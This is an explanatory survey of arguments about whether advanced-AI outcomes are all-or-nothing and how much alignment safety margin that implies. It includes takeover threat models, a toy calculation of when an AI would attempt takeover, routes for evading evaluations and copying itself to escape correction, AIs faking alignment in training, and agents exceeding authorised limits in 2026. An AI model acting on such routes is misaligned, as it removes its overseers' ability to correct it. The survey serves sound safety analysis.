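# Whether outcomes from advanced AI are bimodal, and how much safety margin alignment then needs

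## What it means for AI outcomes to be bimodal

A probability distribution is bimodal when it has two peaks. In discussions of advanced AI, the word describes a forecast with one peak near a very bad outcome for humanity, another near a very good one, and little probability between them. People who reject that forecast expect a graded range of outcomes, in which somewhat better work on AI safety leads to a somewhat better result and a small flaw in an AI system's goals does only a little harm. If outcomes are bimodal, the same flaw may lead to the very bad outcome, so developers would need far stronger assurance before they built such a system or let it act.

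*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes and argues against the all-or-nothing view, which it says is common among people who expect superintelligent AI. On this view, humanity either fails to align AI and loses power for good, or succeeds and uses the aligned AI to solve its other problems. Nobody would then need to prepare now for new weapons, AI-assisted coups or disputes over resources in space, because a misaligned superintelligence would make those problems irrelevant and an aligned one would solve them.

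Forethought's answer is largely about timing. A group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country before superintelligence exists, and would then control the superintelligence that might otherwise have restored the balance of power. Some bargains are also possible only for a limited time. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, but only while neither knows who will win the race. Once one has won, it has no incentive to share.

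It is hard to attribute the all-or-nothing view to particular people in quite this form. Forethought cites a 2011 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and a 2021 post by Beth Barnes, *Considerations on interaction between AI and expected value of the future*. The post is weak support, because Barnes asks whether a future without extinction would by default be utopian or dystopian and lists arguments on each side.

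### Basic terms

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its designers or humanity intend. These intentions can differ, since a system that faithfully serves one company or one general may be aligned with nobody else. A superintelligence is an AI system more capable than humans in virtually all domains. This is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* defines as a system that matches at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Takeover means AI systems gaining control that humans cannot win back.

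Lock-in occurs when values, institutions or a distribution of power become effectively permanent. *Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) gives the examples of a permanent world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital beings, and the allocation of resources beyond Earth. The all-or-nothing view requires something like lock-in, because without it people could later escape a bad state of affairs or lose a good one.

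Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they train a system on an imperfect stand-in, called a proxy, and the system optimises that instead. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system pushes the world towards whatever scores highest on its objective. When the pressure is weak, the gap between the proxy and what the designers want may be barely noticeable. Value fragility is the claim that a world strongly optimised for slightly wrong values is nearly worthless when judged by the right ones.

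A safety margin is the distance between the alignment or reliability that people believe a system has and the level below which failure is catastrophic. A bridge that collapses under 40 tonnes and carries at most 10 has a margin of 30 tonnes. AI developers know neither quantity well, because they cannot measure alignment directly and nobody has found by experiment the level below which a superintelligence becomes catastrophic. Adding safeguards helps only to the extent that they fail independently. If a single fault can defeat several at once, which is called a common-cause failure, five safeguards may protect little better than one.

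### Control, welfare and long-run value

People who call AI outcomes all-or-nothing may be making a claim about who holds power, about how humans fare, or about how much the whole future is worth. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the other two.

The control claim is that either humans or AI systems will end up with all the power. Some people instead expect shared or partial control. The personal essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* predicts that the future will look much like the present, "a compromise between many different stakeholders", and that humans will find it easier to trade with AI systems than others suppose.

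The welfare claim is that if a misaligned AI has taken control, humans get either nothing or nearly everything they could want. The reasoning is that an AI with no concern for people has no reason to leave them any resources, while one with even slight concern could make them very comfortable with a tiny share of its own. Readers of Barnes's post disagreed about whether there are outcomes in between. One argued that failed alignment typically leaves a universe without people, because "person" is a complicated concept and a proxy for it will stop matching it, so if people survive, the AI is probably aligned. Another replied that full alignment is a tiny target surrounded by a broad region of near misses, in which the AI keeps people alive but denies them something important that they value. They disagreed mainly about how large that region is relative to the target, and neither reader gave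 a measurement of either.

The value claim is that the whole long-run future, including the lives of beings who do not yet exist, will be either near-worthless or near-best. MacAskill and Assadi call a precise version of this claim Dichotomy and reject it. The value claim is the most ambitious of the three because defending it requires a theory of what makes a future valuable as well as a prediction of events.

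An outcome can be all-or-nothing in one respect, such as who holds control, and still vary widely in another, such as how well people live. MacAskill and Assadi describe a misaligned superintelligence that disempowers humanity and creates a future of near zero value, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas. The AI has all the control and the long-run future is close to worthless, yet the surviving humans could be anywhere from miserable to content. MacAskill and Assadi also imagine a human dictator over a permanently stable world regime. A human then holds all the power, but the value of the resulting society could fall anywhere from the worst possible to the best, depending on what the dictator wants.

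Losing control of AI may not even be clearly bad under some moral theories. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether unaligned AI is clearly bad under total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of welfare in them. Because that theory gives no special weight to human preferences, the answer depends on whether unaligned systems would be conscious, or bring about consciousness, less often than aligned ones. The essay finds considerations on both sides. Its argument depends on accepting total utilitarianism, so someone who cares chiefly about people alive today has no reason to find it reassuring.

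Someone can be fairly confident that humanity will avoid catastrophe and still expect a poor future. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value from the expected value of the future if humanity does survive. Its illustrative figures are above 80% for survival and below 10% of the best feasible value thereafter. At exactly 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best feasible value. Removing all remaining risk of catastrophe would raise that to 10%, while raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 50% would raise it to 40%. On the all-or-nothing view, the second improvement is unavailable because a surviving civilisation is already near the top. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book that predicts near-certain extinction, takes a similar view. It gives a 2.6% chance that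 misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and perhaps an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. It expects most lost value to come from something other than extinction.

### A two-peaked forecast and a steep response curve

For any of these outcomes, a forecast records what somebody believes will happen, while a response curve describes how the outcome changes with alignment quality. A steep curve has a threshold near which a small change in alignment moves the outcome from terrible to excellent, and a shallow curve has no such threshold. A two-peaked forecast does not imply that the response curve has a threshold, as a short calculation shows.

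Let V be the value of the outcome, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and let it depend on a score s:

V = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is an S-shaped curve. A score of 0 gives V = 0.5, a score of about 2.2 gives 0.9, and a score of about −2.2 gives 0.1. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about the score s follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. That distribution has a single peak, but her distribution for V may have two, because the curve squeezes all very high scores into values just under 1 and all very low scores into values just above 0.

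The probability density of V is proportional to

exp(−L² / 2σ²) / (v(1 − v)), where L = ln(v / (1 − v)).

This density has a peak or a trough where its slope is zero. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives the condition L = σ²(2v − 1), which the reference entry *Logit normal distribution* also lists. The midpoint v = 0.5 always satisfies it, since both sides are then zero. At the midpoint the left side has slope 4 and the right side has slope 2σ², and the left side gets steeper towards the ends. The two sides can therefore meet again only if 2σ² > 4, or σ² > 2. When they do, the midpoint changes from a peak to a trough and a new peak appears on each side.

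| σ | Shape of the forecast for V | Probability between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One peak, at 0.5 | 97% |
| 1.41 (σ² = 2) | One flat peak, about to split | 88% |
| 2 | Two peaks, near 0.02 and 0.98 | 73% |
| 3.3 | Two peaks, very close to 0 and 1 | 49% |
| 10 | Two peaks, very close to 0 and 1 | 17% |

A forecast can have two peaks even when most of its probability lies in the middle. At σ = 2 the peaks are already near the extremes, but almost three quarters of the probability lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The all-or-nothing view also requires that little probability lie in the middle, which in this model means a σ well above 3. Readers therefore learn little from a forecaster who calls outcomes bimodal unless she also states how much probability she puts in the middle.

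The next step is to ask where σ comes from. Let a stand for alignment quality, measured on some fixed scale, let t be the position of the threshold on that scale, and let k be the steepness of the curve. Then s = k(a − t). If the forecaster's best guess for a is exactly t, and her uncertainty about a has standard deviation u, then

σ = k × u.

So σ is steepness (k) multiplied by uncertainty (u). A forecaster who knows alignment quality fairly well (u = 1) in a steep world (k = 10) has the same σ, 10, as one who hardly knows it at all (u = 10) in a shallow world (k = 1). Their forecasts are identical, with two peaks and 17% of the probability in the middle. The peaks reflect a threshold in the steep world but only the forecaster's ignorance in the shallow one. If the second forecaster learned as much as the first, so that u fell to 1, her σ would also fall to 1, the peaks would vanish, and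 97% of her probability would be in the middle.

Although uncertainty about where a system sits on a known curve pushes probability out to the ends, being unsure about the curve itself tends to put some back in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi point out that when someone is unsure which picture of the future is right, the average of a two-peaked distribution and one that is not two-peaked need not be dichotomous. They add that this simple argument fails if the best outcomes are far better on the two-peaked picture.

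The reasons people give for their forecasts need sorting in the same way. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* gives middling outcomes much more probability than does what it calls the standard story on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. One of its reasons is that alignment may be relatively easy. That means real systems will probably land above the threshold, which is a claim about position and is compatible with a very steep curve. Another is that weaker AI systems will arrive first and leave the world more resilient, which would lower the threshold or make it less sharp. These reasons call for different evidence, and the essay doesn't defend either at length.

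### Why the margin depends on the threshold

An outcome counts as catastrophic here if V falls below 0.1. That happens 0.22 units below the midpoint of the curve in the steep world and 2.2 units below it in the shallow world. A system at the midpoint therefore has ten times as much margin in the shallow world, although the forecasts are the same. If its developers have overestimated its alignment by half a unit, V drops from 0.5 to 0.007 in the steep world. In the shallow world it drops to 0.38, which is a serious loss but leaves most of the value in place.

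A margin can be necessary even when the forecast doesn't have two visible peaks. Suppose the curve is still steep and the uncertainty is still one unit, but the best guess for alignment quality is three units above the threshold. About 99.7% of the probability then lies above 0.9 and less than 0.1% below 0.1. This forecast looks simply optimistic, but the threshold is as sharp as before. The forecast is good only because of the three-unit margin. If the threshold is three units higher than the developers think, they are back to an even chance of disaster. How large a margin they should insist on depends on how accurately they can measure alignment and what chance of failure they will accept.

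The S-curve also assumes that more alignment never makes things worse, which favours a simple kind of caution. In the discussion under Barnes's post, the commenter who expected near misses described a "deep pit around the peak", with futures of great suffering close to full alignment. If the true response curve has such a pit, V can fall as alignment improves before it rises again. A partly aligned system might then do more harm than one that was far from aligned, and developers would have to measure their margin from the edge of the pit nearest full alignment.

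## Whether loss of control is all or nothing

The clearest candidate for a threshold is the point at which AI systems could take control of the world and keep it. Until then, people can shut down a system that misbehaves, retrain it and learn from what went wrong, but after that point one failure could leave nobody able to do so. Control would then be all or nothing even if AI systems improved smoothly and most of their failures were minor.

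### The argument from having only one try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide AI development into a period Before, when a misaligned system cannot yet kill everyone or resist correction, and a period After, when it can. They compare the task with launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs once it has left. The argument rests on four premises:

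1. AI systems will become capable enough to win a conflict with humanity.
2. A system that can win such a conflict can also stop people from correcting it.
3. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on systems this strong, and no safe test can settle the matter beforehand.
4. If the methods fail, some system will use its advantage.

Yudkowsky stated the conclusion in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin* (2022), writing that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal." To support the premise about capability, he notes that AlphaZero, a game-playing program, overtook all accumulated human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. This is good evidence that human ability is not a ceiling in Go, but weaker evidence about conflict with a whole society, because Go has exact rules and a program can practise it millions of times at no risk. The premise doesn't strictly need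 superintelligence, though. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that millions of AI systems with roughly human abilities could also threaten humanity if they ran much of the economy and its weapons.

The premise about correction is almost true by definition, since a system that could defeat everyone could defeat anyone who tried to switch it off. But a system might escape correction well before it could defeat everyone, if it could avoid retraining by copying itself to computers outside its developers' control.

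Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) ties the threshold to what he calls a decisive strategic advantage. An AI has one if an attempt by it to take over would succeed. The threshold therefore depends on relative power, and people can raise it without changing the AI by improving computer security or strengthening defences.

Researchers can study only the weaker systems, and what they learn may not apply to a superintelligence. According to *A Closer Look at Before and After*, a supplement on the book's website, an AI's mind is likely to change a good deal as it develops into a superintelligence, and any successors it builds are likely to differ from the system that researchers examined. Applying the earlier lessons to the later system therefore relies on a theory of how such minds change, which can be tested only when an AI has a real chance to betray its developers.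 Soares argued in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) that, for at least some parts of a system's design, people will need a theory of cognition that works on the first high-stakes attempt. He also expected a science of AI minds to make the systems more powerful well before it solved alignment.

Whether a system that could win would actually try depends on what it wants. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at g, leaving people in charge at s, and a failed attempt at 0. If its chance of success is p, it gains from trying when

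p × g > s, or p > s/g.

If s is half of g, the AI tries as soon as its odds pass 50%. It may well lose, and people then learn from a failure they survived. If s is 95% of g, the AI is nearly content with things as they are and waits until its odds pass 95%. A slightly misaligned system may therefore give less warning than a badly misaligned one. Once success is certain, any preference for taking over is enough to make the AI try. The response curve then has a step at s = g, because a system with s just below g takes over and one with s just above g never does.

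That step could lie a long way from perfect alignment. Many goals give a system some reason to acquire power, which philosophers call instrumental convergence. Rory Svarc replies in *Defending Alignment* that this does not show how much power a system will seek or what it will give up to get it. A father wants some power so that he can look after his children, but more power is not always in his interest. Future systems might also want to defer to people, avoid violent conflict or respect procedures. Each of these wishes lowers g relative to s in the calculation above, so a system with enough of them could stay on the safe side of the step even if it were badly flawed in other ways.

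Cappelen and colleagues accept much of this in their reply to critics, but they add that the outcome depends on how people treat AI systems as well as how they train them. Systems that expect their owners to delete them, replace them and frustrate most of their goals have little to lose, so their s is low. Fear of a stronger rival would also lower s, and might lead an AI to try to take control early, even with poor odds of success.

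### What people can learn before the threshold

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks Yudkowsky conflates the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing about it from experiments and failures before then. A comment under *Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes Christiano rejecting the second claim because he expects researchers to learn a great deal by trial and error. Carlsmith agrees that people can learn from non-catastrophic failures, for example by catching AI systems in attempted takeovers. He also points out that people sometimes get complex things right the first time. They landed on the moon by first working in lower-stakes settings that resembled the real one closely enough.

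The moon example is easier than AI in one respect, because an AI might behave differently once it could take control, while gravity did not change when astronauts came to depend on it. A commenter under *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a gap between failures that people can observe and failures that kill the observer. The commenter adds that methods still have to work on both sides of this gap, even if progress across it is smooth.

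This is right, but smooth progress may still shrink the problem. Suppose ten things change when a system crosses the threshold, and each independently has a 90% chance of leaving the safety methods intact. The chance that all ten do is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 99% each, it is about 90%. If developers can meet eight of the changes one at a time in weaker systems, and fix what breaks, only two remain untested, and even at 90% each the chance rises to 81%. So having only one try does not by itself make failure likely. The risk depends on how many important differences appear only above the threshold, which neither side can count. There must be at least one, because no weaker system is in a position to take over successfully.

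### Barriers between intelligence and control

Intelligence gives a system no power until it has some means of acting. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list these means as the freedom to act without approval, money and computers, the authority that people delegate, and coordination with other people or systems. They then trace one possible route to catastrophe, in which a misaligned system passes its evaluations, gets past limits on its access, evades governance, outpaces attempts to intervene, and does damage from which humanity cannot recover. Other routes may bypass some of these barriers. For example, someone who intends harm can use a system that follows its instructions accurately. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step needs its own evidence, and they decline to give a numerical estimate for any of them.

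Their analysis undermines the idea that a system becomes uncontrollable simply by becoming clever, but it does less to undermine the idea of a threshold. They model risk with the same S-shaped function that the welfare or value of an outcome might follow, and add terms for interactions between factors. For example, wider access may add little risk if a system waits for approval at every step, but a great deal if it acts alone. Two modest changes can therefore combine to raise risk steeply, though the equation is smooth and isn't based on data. The result can also be all or nothing even if the risk rises smoothly, just as a dam either bursts or holds even if its chance of bursting increases gradually with the water level.

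In a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue that people would have plenty of warning before AI could drive them extinct. One species drives another extinct by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its environment. They think none of these applies to current AI. AI systems rely on people for electricity, raw materials, chips and networks, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive. It could do without them only if machines ran the mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories. People could intervene at each major step towards such an economy, and at any move to give AI systems control over weapons of mass destruction.

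An AI that needed human workers would have a reason not to kill them, but it could still take control of the institutions that direct their work. The checkpoints also help only if people stop at them, and each step towards automation would make money for somebody. Cappelen and colleagues warn of points of no return as societies come to rely on AI. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about off switches, which work if people notice the danger in time, can find every component involved, and can do without the services the system provides. An organisation may keep the legal right to switch a system off long after becoming unable to operate without it.

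An AI might also persuade people to let it past safeguards. Richards and colleagues propose countering this with training and software, as companies now do with phishing, but they admit that predictions about a superintelligence's tactics offer no concrete strategy. Their argument gives more reason to expect that human extinction would be a long process than to expect that humans would stay in charge during it.

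Uneven capabilities make the threshold even less sharp. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the possibility that intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities with no single scale. A system could then be far better than people at writing software but worse at running a factory, and might pass some of the barriers but be stopped by others. People could therefore lose control partially and then recover it, as developers did in the incidents of 2026, when agents exceeded their authorised limits. But a system that lacked most human abilities could still be dangerous if it excelled at the few that mattered, and tests of its weaker abilities would then be falsely reassuring.

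### Several competing AI systems

The argument from having only one try is easiest to picture with a single AI facing all of humanity. Carlsmith separates this case from one in which several systems could take over only by acting together. He thinks people should try to ensure that no single system could ever take over alone. Joint takeovers are harder to rule out, because people will probably rely on some AI systems to restrain others, but they require every system involved to take part.

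Competition between superintelligent systems could also make the outcome graded rather than all or nothing. Cappelen and colleagues describe a simple model of this in their reply. To put illustrative figures on it, suppose each system has a 50% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity is equally likely to keep everything or lose everything. If there are many, about half are aligned, and if the two groups bargain, humanity's allies end up with about half the resources. Cappelen and colleagues also list ways this could fail: the groups might fight, the misaligned systems might find it easy to destroy humanity whatever their rivals did, or the aligned systems might be weaker because alignment reduces their capability somewhat. They don't conclude whether one system or many would be safer.

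The model also needs the systems to succeed or fail at alignment separately. Real systems share training methods, data and sometimes the same underlying model, so one fault could misalign most of them at once, a common-cause failure. How much sharing would restore the two peaks? Suppose the share of aligned systems follows a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for proportions, with an average of 50%. Let ρ be the correlation between any two systems. Learning that one system is aligned then raises the chance that another is aligned from 50% to

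0.5 + ρ/2.

At ρ = 1/3 this chance is two-thirds and the distribution is flat, so every share of aligned systems from none to all is equally likely. At any higher correlation the distribution has two peaks, one near no aligned systems and one near all of them. On this model, competition makes the outcome graded only if the systems are fairly independent. Systems from rival companies may not be independent enough if the companies all use the same alignment technique.

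Svarc argues that conflicting goals need not end in destruction, citing nation states, which pursue their own citizens' interests, often at others' expense, but mostly don't destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that states deter one another because they have roughly comparable power, and that people may be unable to deter AI systems vastly stronger than themselves. This reply is convincing if one AI dominates but less so if several AI systems can deter each other, although a stable peace among them would not necessarily include people.

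### Slow diffusion

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute the idea that AI will suddenly cross a threshold. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Adoption takes decades because organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around them. Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because regulators and customers demand proof of reliability.

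Narayanan and Kapoor's central distinction is between capability and power, and they define power as the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people can let capability grow while limiting power, using familiar tools like audits, monitoring, fail-safes and rules that give each system only the access it needs. People would trust a system with major tasks only after it had done well on minor ones. In terms of the earlier premises, they deny that a system capable of winning a conflict would ever have the access it needed to do so.

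A good record on minor tasks is weaker evidence of safety if the system can tell that people are testing it, because a system waiting for a better chance to take control would also behave well. The speed at which AI spreads through the whole economy may also be the wrong speed to measure. Hospitals and banks may take twenty years to adopt a system that its developer immediately puts to work with access to the company's computers and research.

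Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, takes a middle position on the related claim that factors other than intelligence hold back science. Many facts about the world take a long time to observe and cannot be worked out by intelligence alone. He expects superintelligence to remove many of today's bottlenecks and run into new ones. He also explains why it is hard to settle this dispute by describing scenarios. People can describe in detail only the routes to catastrophe that don't take superhuman intelligence to find, so a sceptic who asks for details can never see the routes that worry people most, and nobody can check that those routes exist.

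Slow diffusion would be valuable because it would give people more attempts below the threshold and more time between them, but it isn't evidence against a threshold. Even a delay of several decades makes little difference, over the few thousand years that Cappelen and colleagues consider, to whether societies eventually hand over the access that Narayanan and Kapoor want them to withhold.

### Survival stories

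*AI Survival Stories* turns the usual question around. Cappelen and colleagues ask how humanity might survive, and they find four main ways:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
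- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any systems that do have destructive goals.

They treat the four as layers of protection. Humanity survives if any layer holds, so the chance of destruction is the chance that the first layer fails, multiplied by the chance that each later one fails given that the earlier ones have. The table gives the chance that each layer holds in their examples.

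| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

These figures are illustrative, and they are very sensitive to their inputs because the inputs are multiplied together. The pessimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues give this as the ratio between the chances of survival, which in fact differ by a factor of about three. Leonard Dung, one of their critics, adds that the method overstates the risk if it leaves out any survival story. Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle but doubt that they have missed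 much.

The method requires survival to be a yes-or-no matter. Destruction includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to direct their own lives. It does not include AI systems taking political control, provided that people keep a good deal of freedom in private life. Some outcomes that count as takeover are therefore survival stories here, including one in which AI systems rule the Earth and leave humanity in a kind of wildlife refuge. This means the table's figures for the chance of destruction can't be used as the chance of losing control, which could be much higher.

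Kate Vredenburgh, another critic, objects that the scheme ignores futures in which people survive indefinitely in poor conditions. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that such futures are likely, because lasting misery would probably require AI systems to be in control, and if competition for resources led those systems to push people down to subsistence, it would lead them to push people below it too. This argument against a middling outcome assumes that the AI maximises its use of resources. The AI in their own wildlife refuge story doesn't, and an AI like that could leave people with any amount of resources, including just enough to survive in poor conditions.

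The chance of survival also depends on the time span. If the risk of destruction were a constant 0.1% a year, humanity would have only about a 14% chance of surviving 2,000 years. Cappelen and colleagues argue on similar grounds that oversight would have to be almost perfect. They expect new capabilities to get ahead of safety techniques occasionally, even if safety is usually ahead, and they expect developers to use any spare safety margin to build more powerful systems. If survival is defined as yes or no, a small but persistent risk makes failure nearly certain over a long enough period, unless the annual risk falls towards zero.

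### Losing control by degrees

Jan Kulveit and colleagues, in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), argue that people could lose control gradually, without any AI system planning a takeover or seizing power at a particular moment. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI systems take over these roles, the institutions lose a reason to respond to people. A state that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for example, needs its citizens' consent less. People might still vote and choose what to buy, but have less influence over what governments and companies do.

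The losses could also reinforce one another. Those who gain economic power from AI can use it to shape laws, and the new laws can speed up the replacement of people. Any company or country that holds back loses ground to its competitors. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose the ability to influence its own future without any single step looking like a catastrophe.

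Sienicki and Sienicki make room for this in their accounting of risk. The total chance of an existential outcome is

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C),

where C is a sudden catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, E is a permanent loss such as extinction or disempowerment, and Q is the chance of avoiding every such loss after the catastrophe. The last term covers losses that arrive without any catastrophe at all. Someone who prepares only for a takeover attempt is treating that term as zero.

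A toy model shows how a gradual path can still lead to an all-or-nothing end. Let h be human influence over institutions, from 0 to 1, and let it change at the rate

dh/dt = h(1 − h)(h − c).

When h is above c, people have enough influence to win back more, and h climbs to 1. When h is below c, each loss makes the next one easier, and h drifts down to 0. If c is 0.4, a society at 0.41 recovers and one at 0.39 does not, although life in the two would feel much the same at the time and no dramatic event marks the threshold between them.

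The result depends on the model's assumption that each loss of influence leads to further losses. If people defended their remaining influence harder as it shrank, h might settle at some middle value. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that feedback can dampen a disturbance as well as amplify it, and that delegation does permanent harm only when people lose every realistic way to take decisions back. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect amplification, but nobody has measured which kind of feedback is stronger.

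A gradual loss would also be hard to stop in time. Vredenburgh points out that there might be no single year in which AI development raises the risk enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that the total risk must pass any acceptable limit at some point, and that each year's progress makes the next year's harder to refuse. They concede that in practice people may struggle to tell when the risk has passed the limit.

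A permanent loss of control could still be partial. Rival AI systems and governments might agree on terms that guarantee people a fixed share of resources and a say in some decisions, and then make those terms impossible to change. People could never leave that arrangement, but the control it left them could be anywhere between full and none.

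## How humans would fare under slightly wrong values

Writers on AI risk disagree about what would happen if an AI gained so much power that nobody could correct it, and its values were close to human ones but contained a mistake. Some think that almost any mistake in the wrong place would ruin the future. Others think that even an AI with badly wrong values might leave people alive, because sparing them would take almost none of its resources.

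### One missing value

Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009) is the standard statement of the pessimistic view. He claims the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the system that shapes it has inherited human values reliably and in detail. He supports this by imagining minds that lack only one human value. A mind without boredom finds the best experience available and replays it until the end of time. Another mind values the feelings people enjoy but not the things those feelings are about, so it feels that it has helped a friend or made a discovery without doing either. A third values everything except conscious experience, so it makes real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits he doesn't know whether this last mind is possible.

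Yudkowsky argues that a superintelligence would see endless repetition as pointless only if it already cared about variety. An efficient optimiser explores its options for as long as exploring is useful, then keeps repeating the best one it has found. Humans get bored because evolution happened to make us value some novelty for its own sake, and other minds need not share that value.

He thinks only some single losses would destroy all value, though his summary, "A single blow and all value shatters", is broader. He would welcome a galaxy full of beings whose pleasures he could never understand, provided values descended from human ones had shaped it. *In Praise of Boredom* names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the most important human qualities. Losing any one of them would destroy most of the future's expected value, but people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved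 only these three. On this account, an AI could get a great deal wrong about human values and still produce a good future, as long as it got the few vital ones right.

### Measuring the distance between values

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, objects in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* that Yudkowsky's examples all omit a value entirely. People can make that mistake when they write a description by hand. They might forget a face's nostrils, for example, but a machine-learning system trained on faces would usually produce something very face-like. Values learned from data might likewise be slightly wrong in many places without any being missing. Even if such a system kept control permanently, Grace thinks people might recognise the result as a "wondrous utopia", though not the best one they could have imagined.

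John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, replies that nobody has defined the distance between two sets of values. Two descriptions of a good life may look almost identical to a person and be far apart in an AI's internal representation of the world. He sketches a toy model, which he says has a long list of problems, in which value falls away from the best possible world faster in some directions than in others. With made-up numbers and only two directions, it might look like this:

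V = 1 − 100x² − y²

Here x and y measure how far the AI moves the world from the best world along each direction. An error of 0.1 along y loses 1% of the value, and an error of 0.1 along x loses all of it. Errors about boredom and consciousness would lie along x. A developer who knew only that the error was 0.1 could not tell whether it was trivial or fatal. The error along x would be harmless if something prevented the AI from moving the world in that direction, so the damage depends on both the AI's values and what it can change.

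Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, answers that machine learning is good at learning which things are similar. Simple hand-written rules for recognising images or speech would be fragile too, yet learned systems handle both tasks well. Wentworth doubts that this carries over to values, because a system can predict images accurately without grouping them as people do, and safety depends on the system agreeing with people about which outcomes are alike.

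One commenter suggested finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether it looks like a cat. According to an account the commenter quoted, researchers who optimise an image to excite a network's neurons tend to get noise and meaningless patterns. This is some evidence that learned concepts can fail under strong optimisation even when they work well on ordinary cases. Shah thinks that image collections are too limited to teach human concepts and that richer data would help. He accepts that things would be reasonably likely to go badly if an AI's understanding of human values stayed the same while its abilities grew, but he expects a real system to go on learning. An AI that was trying to help people would have reason to learn more about them after it took power, but one that already pursued a fixed set of values would have little reason to replace them.

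Shah and Wentworth traced part of their disagreement to the kind of assurance they wanted. Shah was predicting what would probably happen, while Wentworth wanted something people could check beforehand. Wentworth compared the problem to building the world's largest bridge, which no engineer would approve merely because smaller bridges of the same design had stood. If Shah is right, an AI's values might be well inside the safe region, but developers could not show this without a way to measure how far the values are from its edge.

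Alex Turner, in his review of Grace's post, complains that both sides left out what happens after an error in the AI's values. He treats fragility as sensitivity to a change in values, which depends on both the change and the system that acts on it. The same flawed values might do far more harm in an AI that pursues them to the limit than in one that optimises mildly. Steve Byrnes, in a comment Turner singles out, gives the example of an AI that respects people's wish for autonomy and asks permission before doing anything irreversible. Such an AI could hold decisive power and still accept correction.

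Another reply is that the error need not be small. An AI that pretends to share its developers' goals will do well in training no matter what its real goals are. Training then stops pulling those goals towards the intended ones, and the two could be entirely different. Grace's face analogy covers systems that learn imperfectly, but not systems that deceive their trainers.

### Human values against one another

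In 2024 Carlsmith defined value fragility as a claim about two agents of any kind whose values differ slightly, even after each has thought them through. A future optimised very intensely for one agent's values will, by default, be worth little by the other's. The intensity matters because similar values lead to similar actions in familiar situations. Two people may both want to feed the hungry and avoid cruelty, though one cares about the total amount of happiness and the other only about preventing suffering. With unlimited power, the first might fill the universe with blissful minds, while the second might leave it empty.

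The definition applies to people as well as machines. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith says some of his friends would accept an eternity of the same perfect experience, or a blissful life inside a simulation. By Yudkowsky's standards, these friends would wreck the future if they controlled it. Carlsmith thinks plenty of humans would do far better than an AI that turned everything into paperclips. But anyone who agrees has accepted that some differences in values are survivable, and needs a reason to think an AI's differences would not be. One possible reason is that humans would converge on similar values if they reflected long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

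Some pairs of values also avoid the problem. People who care mainly about preventing suffering would not much mind a lifeless universe of paperclips. An agent that wants at least one paperclip can be fully satisfied in a world that someone else has optimised for paperclips. And if one agent gives some weight to what the other values, its optimisation may promote those values too.

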